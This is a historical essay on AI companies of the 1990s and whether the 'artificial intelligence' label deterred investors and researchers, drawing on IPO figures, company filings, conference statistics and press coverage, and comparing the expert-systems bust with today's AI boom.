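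A factory plan has constraints too. If a delivery of motors is three days late, some orders will have to wait, and the machines meant for them will be free. Giving those machines other work may use up parts that another order needs. i2's software modeled the whole production process and calculated how one change would affect the rest. Sidhu said earlier computers lacked the power to do this at a reasonable price.

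Phillips calls i2 "a modern-day expert systems company", but it did not sell a general reasoning tool. It began with manufacturing and tried to measure its success by the money customers saved. In 1994 it hired Greg Brady, a marketing executive from Oracle, to run field operations. The following year it added to its products two programs for scheduling work in steel mills from Carnegie Group, one of the 1980s AI vendors.

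i2 went public in April 1996 and had revenue of $362 million in 1998, ten times Inference's revenue in the best year of its published results. In April 1999 the stock market valued i2 at $1.8 billion, about five times its annual revenue. Investors were paying roughly nine times as much for each dollar of pcOrder's revenue. Both companies had AI roots, so the internet and the hope of faster growth probably explain the gap.

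By then i2 was also presenting itself as an internet company. In its 1998 annual report, i2 quoted a Forrester Research forecast that online sales might rise from $80 billion that year to $3.2 trillion in 2003. Sales would have to more than double every year for five years, which made the forecast bolder than Arthur D. Little's for AI in 1986. In a 2000 filing, i2 named as customers Ford, General Motors and Texas Instruments, which had all bought shares in AI companies in the 1980s.

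The boom's end left i2 smaller, but it survived. Its sales in 2006 were $279.7 million, 23% below those of 1998.

### Calico, Selectica and Firepond

Before the web, only salespeople had access to configurators, according to CIO's *Complex commerce*. Online shops let customers use them directly, so manufacturers needed software that a complete beginner could use without ordering a product that couldn't be built. Plotkin, in *Selectica IPO Leaps Higher on First Day*, names Trilogy, Calico, Selectica and Firepond as leading suppliers.

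Calico's software reduced order-entry errors by 30% at Cisco, the network equipment maker, whose sales staff used it on laptops. Calico could turn a manufacturer's existing parts lists into constraints and rules, which saved some of the work of interviewing specialists. *E-Commerce for the Big Boys*, an Internet News article for investors before the IPO, called the configurator an expert system. It also warned that Calico had never made a profit and that four customers accounted for 52% of its revenue.

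Investors bought the shares anyway. Later in 1999, Tech Monitor put Calico's market value at $2.2 billion, more than 100 times its sales of $21.4 million in the latest fiscal year. Calico lost $15.3 million that fiscal year.

Selectica's chief technology officer was Sanjay Mittal, a former researcher at Xerox's PARC laboratory. The company's configurator was a rewrite of software from his earlier firm, Catalogics. Tech Monitor reported a claim that one customer, Ascend Communications, had cut its training for salespeople from six months to three. It also reported that the software could not yet handle products designed from scratch for each order, such as aircraft.

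A later version of Selectica's software cost $150,000 per server and another $25,000 for each developer, according to Tech Monitor. BMW used it to answer 10,000 enquiries a day on three servers. The shell vendors of the 1980s had charged less, but a customer could not put a shell into public use within the eight to twelve weeks that Selectica promised.

These are the share sales of four companies that sold configurators, plus Blaze, whose product was a rule engine:

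| Company | Year | Shares sold | Price | Money raised before fees | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pcOrder | 1999 | 2.2 million | $21 | $46 million | $47.125 at the first day's close |
| Calico | 1999 | 3.9 million | $14 | $55 million | $69 later that year |
| Firepond | 2000 | 5 million | $22 | $110 million | $60 at the first day's opening |
| Blaze | 2000 | 4 million | $16 | $64 million | $35 at the first day's opening |
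| Selectica | 2000 | 4 million | $30 | $120 million | $97 at the first day's opening |

Together they raised about $395 million. The six AI companies in the earlier table had raised a little over $184 million across all their venture rounds. Prices had risen in the meantime, and public shareholders are not venture investors, but the $395 million is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors refused to finance AI methods.

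Some analysts suggested that Oracle, SAP and Siebel, large software companies that were moving into the same market as Firepond, might be wiser investments (Plotkin, *Big E-Tail Enablers Seen as Best Long-Term Bets*).

Selectica's *Form 10-K Annual Report* (2003) states that the stock held by its outside shareholders was worth $56.5 million by September 2002, less than half of what the IPO alone had raised. eWeek reported that Firepond restructured twice in 2001, a few months after it bought Brightware.

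These falls are weak evidence about AI because most newly listed companies suffered them too. WilmerHale's *2000 IPO Market Ends Wild Ride on Down Note* found that nearly two thirds of the companies that went public in 2000 ended the year below their offering price.

### HNC and card fraud

HNC Software, founded in California in 1986, sold neural networks rather than rules or constraints. Its best-known product, Falcon, went on sale in September 1992. Falcon compared each credit card purchase with the cardholder's habits and recent patterns of fraud, and estimated the probability that it was fraudulent.

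A very small version might start with a score of −6 and add to it:

- 2 points if the purchase is at least five times the cardholder's usual amount
- 1.5 points if the card has never been used in that country
- 2.5 points if this is the third purchase within an hour

A standard formula turns the score *s* into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a cardholder who normally spends $60 buys a $600 television at a local shop. Only the first condition applies, so the score is −4 and the probability of fraud is 1.8%. The bank's expected loss is about $11, and it will probably approve the purchase. If all three conditions apply, the score is 0, the probability is 50% and the expected loss is $300, so it is worth calling the customer.

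The program sets these points itself. It starts with arbitrary ones, estimates the risk of thousands of past purchases, and adjusts the points whenever its estimates differ from what happened. A neural network combines many such calculations and feeds the results of some into others, so it can learn that a large purchase is suspicious at one kind of shop and normal at another.

Inference Corporation had to get the rules for American Express's Authorizer's Assistant from specialists, while HNC needed records of past purchases showing which ones were fraudulent. Card companies already kept these records, and new cases of fraud added to them every day. This gave HNC the same advantage over expert systems that relational databases had.

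HNC went public in 1995. In 2002 it agreed to be sold to Fair Isaac, which also came to own Blaze Advisor. Fenwick & West, HNC's law firm, valued the deal at about $810 million. Even after the crash, HNC was worth far more than Trilogy had valued pcOrder at in its offer.

HNC counts as an AI company only under a broader definition of AI than most specialists used when it was founded. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that AI textbooks of the 1980s had dropped neural networks, and that the revival of neural networks took place mostly outside the leading AI laboratories. HNC would have had little reason to call its product artificial intelligence in 1992, even if the term had been popular with investors.

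### Recommendations and "intelligent agents"

Online shops also bought software that recommended products. Net Perceptions, founded in July 1996, came from GroupLens, a University of Minnesota research project that predicted which internet discussion messages a reader would like. The project used collaborative filtering, which matches people with similar tastes on the assumption that they will agree again.

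Suppose Anna gives one novel five stars and a second novel one star. Ben rates both books the same way and gives a third book five stars. Carla has the opposite opinion of the first two and gives the third book one star. The third book's average rating is three stars, which is little help to Anna. Since her ratings match Ben's, the program predicts she will give it five.

The researchers tested whether such personal predictions were better than averages. Konstan (2001), one of the project's leaders, reports results for several discussion groups. In a group about the Linux operating system, the personal predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with readers' actual ratings, compared with 0.41 for the average. In a group about recipes, the figures were 0.33 and 0.05. The average did worse for recipes probably because people are less likely to agree about food than about a technical answer.

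Amazon adopted the software in 1997, when its catalogue listed 1.1 million titles. Net Perceptions went public in April 1999 at $14 a share. In January 2000 it agreed to buy a data-analysis company for 2.24 million of its own shares, worth about $116 million according to KDnuggets (2000). That put each share at nearly $52, 3.7 times the offering price nine months earlier. An investment firm later took over what remained of Net Perceptions and used it to buy industrial businesses.

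Firefly grew out of Ringo, a recommendation system developed at MIT, and first did business as Agents Inc. Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab was a leading researcher in this area. The *strategy+business* article *Pattie Maes and Her Agents Provocateurs* introduced her work on shopping software as artificial intelligence and gave no sign that the term might put off business readers.

An agent, in this sense, is a program that acts on a user's behalf, for example by searching several shops for the lowest price. The word was fashionable in sales brochures, but it was also current among academics, and marketers had not invented it as a substitute for "AI". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made intelligent agents "the unifying theme" of their 1995 textbook, which became the standard introduction to AI.

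Autonomy, a spin-off of the British neural-network firm Cambridge Neurodynamics, also sold the technology as "intelligent agents" that tracked what employees read and looked for similar material. In Tech Monitor's *Autonomy has Agentware intelligent web agent search tool*, the company compared the product to a personal secretary.

### What the companies called their technology

The descriptions below come from the companies' own documents. Only Blaze's is from an IPO prospectus; the others are from annual reports, press releases and a company profile.

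| Company | Link with AI | Document | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNC | Neural networks | HNC's annual report for 1998 | "neural-network predictive decision engines" |
| i2 | Founder from Texas Instruments' AI laboratory | i2's annual report for 1998 | "constraint-based methodology" |
| i2 | The same | Company profile, June 2000 | "intelligent planning and optimization software" |
| Net Perceptions | Collaborative filtering | Press release, January 2000 | "realtime personalization solutions" |
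| Blaze | Formerly the shell vendor Neuron Data | Blaze's registration statement, 2000 | "rules-based expert system", for its first product |
| Firepond | Owner of Brightware | Firepond's annual report for fiscal 2001 | "advanced intelligence engines" |
| Selectica | Constraints and rules | Selectica's annual report for fiscal 2002 | "Interactive Selling System" |

None of these phrases is "artificial intelligence", though the term may appear elsewhere in the same documents. The phrases show what the companies chose to emphasise. HNC and Blaze named their methods, i2 and Firepond used "intelligent" or "intelligence" as a selling point, and Selectica and Net Perceptions described the customer's problem.

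HNC's language hardly changed in this period. In a 1993 press release, reposted on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993), it called itself "the world's leader in the application of neural networks". HNC Software's *HNC's Business as of December 31, 2000* still mentioned neural networks.

Other companies did use the full term. In August 1999 Vanguard Software announced a package for building websites "that use artificial intelligence", according to Internet News' *Vanguard Ships AI Package* (1999). The package was meant for tasks such as valuing stocks and making medical diagnoses, which 1980s vendors had also promised. The company Artificial Life sold a program that guided visitors around websites. Its paper *ALife-WebGuide* discusses how much artificial intelligence is "enough" for such a product.

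Outsiders used the term too. In Computerworld's *Web searches gain smart user interface*, published when Selectica was still selling a $10,000 developer's kit, the analyst Clay Ryder said its "artificial-intelligence, rules-based interface" could also be useful for managing networks. He doubted whether the company had found a specific problem to solve, but did not treat the AI as a drawback.

AI researchers saw the web as an opportunity. O'Leary, of the University of Southern California, called it "a perfect environment for AI". In 1999 the AAAI held a workshop on AI for electronic commerce, and its *Artificial Intelligence for Electronic Commerce* lists papers on constraints, collaborative filtering and automated customer service. AI researchers therefore regarded the methods of Trilogy, Net Perceptions and Brightware as AI.

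The companies also had a strong reason to talk about the internet, whatever investors thought of AI. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that shares of companies that changed to internet-style names gained about 74% more than market movements would explain over the ten days around the announcement. The effect was similar whether or not a company did much business online.

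A gain of that size would add $37 million to the value of a company worth $50 million. Managers could have chosen "commerce" or ".com" over a name that mentioned AI for that reason alone, without being ashamed of AI. Calico Technology became Calico Commerce, and Trilogy called its spinoffs pcOrder.com and CarOrder.com. The study did not test names that mentioned AI, so it cannot show whether they would have lowered the share price.

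### Companies that left no prospectus

Venture investors also financed people from the old AI laboratories. Silicon Spice, which came out of MIT's AI laboratory, designed special chips, as Symbolics had, but for telephone equipment. It raised $3.3 million in 1997 and $7 million in 1998. Kleiner Perkins, one of the firms that had backed Palladian, joined the second round.

A list of companies that raised money is a biased sample because it leaves out any founders whom investors turned down for using the words "artificial intelligence". No prospectus would record such a rejection, and often the company would never have been formed. The success of Trilogy and i2 shows that AI methods could get funding, but the number of similar companies that failed to get it is unknown.

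The total invested during the boom is also a poor measure of how investors felt about AI. Much of the money went to online shops, websites and communications networks that needed no AI, and investing in them did not mean rejecting expert systems.

A study of IPOs would miss companies such as Ascent Technology. Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI Laboratory, founded it with three colleagues in 1986. It took no venture capital, and Phillips suggests that Winston's connection with the laboratory may have made investors wary. Its first product assigned aircraft to airport gates for Continental Airlines. The expert system was a small part of the product, and most of the work went into connecting it to the airline's other software.

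After several difficult years, Ascent spent ten weeks writing a program that helped the American military move troops and supplies to the Persian Gulf for the 1991 war. This gave it a reference to show other customers. Delta Air Lines used Ascent's software at its Atlanta hub and saved $50,000–$100,000 a day, according to Winston. In 1999 Ascent had about 30 employees, and about a third of its revenue came from DARPA.

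## What the words "artificial intelligence" cost and earned, 1988 to 2026

Patrick Winston's account of Ascent is one of the few direct reports that the AI label frightened investors. But an investor in 1991 could have turned down an expert system company simply because Palladian had closed and Symbolics was losing money. The label itself did harm only if the same product or proposal would have done better under another name, and few witnesses distinguished the label's effect from investors' doubts about the business.

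A 1988 essay in Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, credits the term "artificial intelligence" with helping to create a "self-conscious community" of researchers. But it says that early AI researchers made themselves "hostage to critics" by exaggerating what was coming, and that the critics also resented the assumptions built into the name.

### What investors and sellers remembered

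Phillips writes that "most financiers avoided" AI firms in the early 1990s. Her interviews partly support this, but she gives no figures and names no investor who stayed away. Her company histories also include AICorp's share sale in 1990 and Inference's funding round in 1991. Her remark is about the firms rather than what they called themselves.

She is more specific about Ascent, writing that Winston's connection with MIT's AI laboratory "may have tainted" the company's ability to talk to venture capitalists, who were "still scared" of AI. Her source is an October 1998 interview with Winston, who had co-founded the company twelve years earlier and was her thesis supervisor. The sentence is her paraphrase, and it doesn't mention any investor who refused. Ascent started in 1986, when Teknowledge was going public and Palladian still had its investors' support, so any fear that Winston met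 probably came later.

In the late 1990s, Ascent openly advertised on its website that it combined "advanced database, artificial intelligence, and data-mining technologies". Its first customer, Continental Airlines, seems to have worried more about the company's size than its use of AI. Their contract let either side keep the gate-assignment program if the other went bankrupt, supposedly because Continental thought a startup might disappear. Continental went bankrupt instead, and Ascent kept the program.

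The bluntest statement from the software trade comes from *AI By Any Other Name* (2005), a column in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. It says that after the bust, nothing killed a product more surely than having "AI" in its name, and that vendors avoided the label. The claim is directly about the label, but the column names no product that failed because of it. The column is also careless with figures, saying Lucid raised $25 million, while Phillips puts the total at $15 million.

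According to the same column, the magazine AI Expert ran from 1986 to 1994, so its publisher kept selling a product with "AI" in the title through the worst years of the bust. And Brightware's marketing director found that banks liked the term. Sellers may have had different experiences with different groups of customers.

### Researchers who renamed their work

The evidence of embarrassment among researchers is better. Alan Mackworth, an AI researcher at the University of British Columbia, told Robert Boyd of Knight Ridder Newspapers in October 2005 that "people were embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers." This is one man's recollection, and it concerns the name rather than the funding. He added that the field was "coming back".

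Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) also says that, from the late 1980s, researchers gradually gave up the term "artificial intelligence" in favour of narrower ones such as neural networks, agent technology and case-based reasoning. In 1984, Drew McDermott had included hurried renaming in his worst-case scenario.

Funding proposals would be stronger evidence than memories, because applicants had money at stake when they chose their words. Senator says that such proposals avoided the term, but he is describing how booms end in general and cites none.

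One document from the period is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In 1994 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) advised ARPA, as DARPA was then called, on research for the next ten years. Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, used "intelligent systems" in the title where "artificial intelligence" would have fitted. They may have wanted to avoid a term the agency associated with disappointing results. But the AAAI had the term in its own name and the report appeared in AI Magazine, so the title would not have hidden the connection from ARPA.

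Barbara Grosz, the society's president at the time, later described 1993–95 as a period of "identity challenges". The hopes of the mid-1980s had not come true, and people still worried about an AI winter. *Whither AI* (Grosz, 2005) describes the society's main task as explaining what AI could realistically contribute. Its leaders were trying to defend the name "AI" rather than replace it.

### What the counts measure

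Figures don't depend on people's memories, but most of them measure how much people talked about AI, which can fall without any stigma. Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, uses Google's count of words in a large collection of English texts. "Expert systems" was about as common as "artificial intelligence" at its peak in the late 1980s. Both terms became much rarer in the 1990s. By 2010 writers were using "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at the peak, and use was still falling. Much of the writing at the peak was about an industry that then collapsed, so a large drop was likely whatever people thought of the name.

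Conference attendance has a similar weakness. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, charts only the AAAI conference and finds that attendance was stable from 1995 but far below its mid-1980s peak.

Many of the missing people had never been researchers. In *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, Buchanan (2005) says the expert systems boom increased attendance and trade shows brought the society substantial income. At the 1984 conference in Austin, two thirds of the 3,000 or so participants came from outside academia. If they had all stopped coming, attendance would have fallen to about 1,000 even with every academic still there.

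The number of papers submitted is a better guide to what researchers did. ConfIDent's *AAAI 1986* (2023), an entry in a database of scientific conferences, records 817 submissions for the peak year. Its *AAAI 1990* (2023) records 892, 9% more. Until at least 1990, researchers were still eager to present work at a conference with "artificial intelligence" in its name.

Between 1995 and 2010, no one won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work in AI. Haigh counts sixteen successive committees that preferred advances in areas such as databases and cryptography. The gap is weak evidence that AI had lost prestige, and it tells us little about the quality of research at the time, because the prize often honours work that is decades old. Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy won it in 1994, in the middle of the AI winter, for work begun long before. Judea Pearl, who ended the gap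 in 2011, had published his main book on the subject in 1988. The gap also can't show whether the committees disliked the name "artificial intelligence".

Senator counted words in the titles of papers at Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence (IAAI), a conference for systems already in use:

| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
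| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

The share of titles containing "expert" barely fell in these counts, from 24% in the first four years (22 of 92) to 22% in the last four (15 of 67). Over the same period, the term "expert systems" disappeared from titles at the main AAAI conference, so researchers dropped it before the people running such systems did. The sample is biased, though, because anyone ashamed of AI was unlikely to submit a paper to a conference named after it.

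### Thirty years of the New York Times

The most careful measurement comes from Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016 and worked in these steps:

1. They picked out every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all.
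2. Three paid readers rated each paragraph for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked specific hopes and fears.
3. The researchers dropped paragraphs that the readers considered irrelevant and grouped the rest by article and year.
4. They divided each year's number of AI articles by everything the newspaper had published that year.

The share of the newspaper's articles that were about AI began to fall around 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Complaints about slow progress were more common in the early years than later. Readers were therefore more likely to forget about AI than to despise it.

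This is evidence against a public disgrace, but the method can't detect people who avoided the term. For example, the sample would have excluded an article that called HNC's fraud detector a "neural network" unless the article also used one of the three search terms. The readers also agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic.

Coverage was also a poor guide to investment. In 1995, the year with the fewest articles, Carnegie Group, Inference and HNC all sold shares to the public.

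### What continued at the universities

Haigh found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that many established professors left for other fields. AI even became a more regular part of computer science degrees. In 1968, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, recommended an AI course only for master's students and some undergraduates. In 1991, after Palladian had closed and Texas Instruments had given up its Lisp machine, the ACM listed AI and robotics as one of ten areas that every student should cover, though with only nine hours of lectures.

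Younger researchers had a harder time. Haigh writes that AI grants became scarcer, which left fewer openings for graduate students and new PhDs. A tenured professor could wait for the field to recover, but a student choosing a subject in 1992 had good reason to describe the work in terms that funders liked.

The decline may also have been mainly American and British. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh warns that English-language histories treat the field as almost entirely Anglo-American, so they may omit other exceptions.

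Meanwhile the methods changed. Traditional AI programs mostly treated statements as true or false. Pearl's Bayesian networks gave each statement a probability and updated it as new facts arrived. The printer help desk from the earlier section can serve as an example. Suppose 10% of printers that produce blank pages have an empty cartridge. The warning light comes on in 90% of those printers, and by mistake in 5% of the others. When a customer reports that the light is on, the program works out how likely it is that the cartridge is empty:

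(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 67%

A full network links many such calculations, so one new fact can change a whole series of probabilities.

A researcher could honestly have called this work statistics. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI from the start. But Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig titled their 1995 textbook, which paid special attention to these methods, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. When MIT later merged its AI laboratory with its computer science laboratory, it kept "Artificial Intelligence" in the new name.

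### Three other reasons to drop the label

Many AI researchers complained that people stopped calling a technique AI once it worked. *Prospect* calls this "the AI effect" and gives handwriting recognition as an example. "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical," said Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory. Sara Hedberg, an AAAI spokeswoman who had spent years correcting reporters ready to declare AI dead, pointed out in gihyo.jp's *Pacific Connection* that even her dishwasher used a technique from AI research. William Janeway had suggested in 1983 that the profitable parts of AI might no longer count as AI.

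The AI effect explains why few people thought of airline scheduling or fraud detection as AI. It can't explain why a researcher would leave the term out of a funding proposal, since the proposed work has not succeeded yet.

Sellers also had an ordinary commercial reason to change their language. As an industry matures, sellers tend to name the customer's problem instead of the technique that solves it. A bank manager with too many customer e-mails has a budget for handling them, but probably none for artificial intelligence. Phillips's examples from 1999 are Pegasystems, which sold "customer relationship management", and Kana Communications, which sold e-mail management. The business rules software and online sales tools of the late 1990s also fit this pattern.

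This explanation fits researchers less well. Prospect says they adopted terms such as "neural networks" and "case-based reasoning". These terms name techniques, and most customers would have found them harder to understand than "artificial intelligence".

Some researchers did not need to drop the AI label because they had never worked under it. Haigh, drawing on the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, writes that people working on pattern recognition formed a largely separate community from the 1950s onwards, often in engineering schools. Mackworth (2005) says in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI* that early AI researchers vigorously attacked and excluded rivals such as pattern recognition, neural networks "and even probability theory".

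In the 1970s, a speech recognition group at IBM under Fred Jelinek began to predict words from their frequency in large collections of text, without trying to program the rules of English. By 1984, its system could reliably transcribe a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. ARPA had classified its own speech program of the 1970s as AI, but IBM did not think of Jelinek's work that way even before the bust, so the bust can't explain its choice of words.

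The division was still there in 2011, when Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to help select its papers and few were interested. He later wrote that many of them would be irritated to have the label "AI" on their work, because to them it meant a "long list of failed ideas". The two explanations therefore overlap, since many of these researchers had never belonged to the AI community and the field's reputation gave them another reason not to join.

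### What would tell these reasons apart

Each explanation predicts something different about who dropped the label and when:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Stigma | The same people stop using the term after about 1987, even for unproven work, and get more money or customers as a result |
| The AI effect | Successful products lose the label first, while unproven research keeps it |
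| Sellers name the problem | Makers of software with no connection to AI change their descriptions in the same way |
| Separate communities | The researchers did not call their work AI before 1987 either |

A company's board minutes or a dated early draft of a proposal would leave little doubt about the motive if they showed someone replacing "artificial intelligence" because a funder disliked it. McDonald's remark in 1986 comes close, but the companies she described feared that their clients would find AI too powerful.

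Success rates alone would not show whether the term "artificial intelligence" hurt a proposal. Suppose an agency in 1992 had funded 30 of 100 proposals that mentioned "decision support" and only 20 of 100 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The reviewers may have disliked the term, or the better applicants may have moved to newer methods with newer names. To separate these causes, the agency would have had to give the same proposals to two groups of reviewers and change only the term. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment at the time.

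Another possible test would use share prices, repeating the study of dot-com names with companies that removed "AI" from their names. But there may be too few of these companies, and AICorp, the obvious candidate, changed its name as part of a merger.

### How the label came back

The signs of recovery appeared at different times. Mackworth was talking about a revival in 2005. In 2007 the Dr. Dobb's website published *AI: It's OK Again!*, after a University of Alberta program had worked out how to play checkers without ever losing. New York Times coverage of AI rose sharply in late 2009, while the term "artificial intelligence" was still becoming rarer in Google's collection of texts.

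In 2011 IBM's Watson, which the company openly promoted as artificial intelligence, beat human champions on the quiz show "Jeopardy!". IBM then lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on this success.

A breakthrough in 2012 brought back large-scale investment. AlexNet, a neural network by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, easily won a contest in recognising the contents of photographs. It used many layers of artificial neurons and ran on cheap graphics processors, which could do many calculations at once. Companies soon applied similar networks to speech, translation and other problems.

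At first the money went to work labeled "machine learning" and "deep learning". According to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the fifth article in Haigh's *Communications of the ACM* series, writers in the 2010s came to use "machine learning" more often than "artificial intelligence" or even "computer science". Investors were therefore funding the technology again some years before its developers went back to calling it "artificial intelligence".

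Attendance at conferences had also begun to climb. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* reports that six of the seven largest AI conferences drew 27,396 people in 2018, after average growth of 21% a year since 2011. Growth at that rate for seven years means that attendance almost quadrupled:

1.21⁷ ≈ 3.8

Several of these people would not have called their subject AI ten years earlier. The neural network researchers' conference, which began in 1987, was much larger than the AAAI's by the 2010s.

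Haigh finds it remarkable that the old name returned, because the computer industry usually makes old ideas exciting by renaming them, and here it gave new technology an old name. He believes popular culture explains the choice, since almost everyone has seen artificial intelligence in films, while "machine learning" sounds technical. He adds that the name helped company leaders sound plausible when they predicted superhuman machines.

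Haigh states this as his conviction and doesn't test it. A simpler reason may have contributed. A program that only recognises faces doesn't need a name as grand as "artificial intelligence", but no narrower name easily fits a chatbot that writes letters, answers questions and produces computer code.

Household appliances show how far the term "artificial intelligence" had recovered. In 2002 Prospect listed washing machines among the everyday products containing AI techniques that nobody noticed. In 2017 the computer scientist David Parnas complained in Communications of the ACM that sellers boasted of AI in washing machines without ever defining the term.

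Some programmers still disliked the term because it misled people, not because the technology had failed. Simon Willison had worried that it would make readers think of a science fiction character like Data from "Star Trek". In January 2024 he decided to use the term anyway and trust readers to understand.

### What the name promises now

The label now raises expectations, as it did in the early 1980s. Haigh reports that companies in many industries had begun to promote their AI investments when presenting results to shareholders, and he links this to a worldwide rise in share prices. In June 2024 Nvidia, which makes most of the processors that AI models run on, became the most valuable company in the world.

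The name can also mislead customers. Haigh argues that it leads people to expect the strict logic of a computer in a film. His example is Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a court document that cited nonexistent cases. When the other side challenged the cases, Schwartz asked the program for copies, and it produced fake ones. Haigh was writing about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but his point about the name does not depend on how good a particular model is.

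Senator cites an estimate from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Gill's survey found that about a third of early expert systems were still thriving in 1992. The two figures can't be compared directly, because Gill studied applications that had been successful enough to appear in a catalogue, while a pilot is a trial that a company may expect to abandon. Senator also quotes a figure that 78% of organisations used AI for at least one purpose.

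### The two booms compared

Senator and Haigh both set the expert systems boom beside the present one. Senator compares it with the boom in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Haigh compares the AI of the 1970s to 1990s with that of the 21st century. The main differences are these:

| | Earlier AI | Present boom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | More than $252 billion in 2024 | Senator |
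| Where the knowledge comes from | Rules written by people | Text from the internet | Senator |
| AAAI paper titles that name the technique | 9 in 1982 | 264 in 2025 | Senator |
| Special hardware | Small numbers of machines, mostly for research laboratories | Processors from some of the richest companies in the world | Senator |
| Main source of money | Government | Investors | Haigh |
| Use | Rarely outside the laboratory | Widespread on the big technology companies' platforms | Haigh |

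Haigh's descriptions of the earlier period oversimplify the expert systems industry. Private investors paid for most of the companies' expansion, and published sources record 440 expert systems in business use. But he is right about the difference in scale.

American consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so investment in 2024 was still more than 80 times the 1985 figure after adjusting for inflation. The two investment figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, and neither measures sales. By Phillips's figures, sales of expert systems and Lisp hardware totaled $159 million in 1985, less than a sixth of that year's estimated investment. Haigh reports that OpenAI spent more than $100 million just to train GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Without adjusting for inflation, that is nearly two thirds of the 1985 sales total.

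The shell vendors were small companies that depended on their next funding round. Many of today's investors, such as Google and Microsoft, have large profits from other businesses and can keep paying through several bad years, which Lucid's investors were not willing to do. But a loss of confidence would now affect far more people than it did in the 1980s, when even the largest AI companies were small.

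Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways. People may become disillusioned and stop funding the technology, as they did with expert systems. They may learn its limits gradually and use it as part of larger systems, which is the outcome he hopes for. Or the technology may meet or exceed expectations and transform the world, as the internet did. He considers this possible for large language models.

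Even then, Haigh expects investors to lose money. Investors in the 1990s were right that the internet would be important, but they paid too much for internet shares. In March 2000 Cisco, the network equipment maker, was briefly the most valuable company in the world. When Haigh wrote his article, Cisco had higher sales and profits than in 2000 but was no longer among the 50 most valuable companies.
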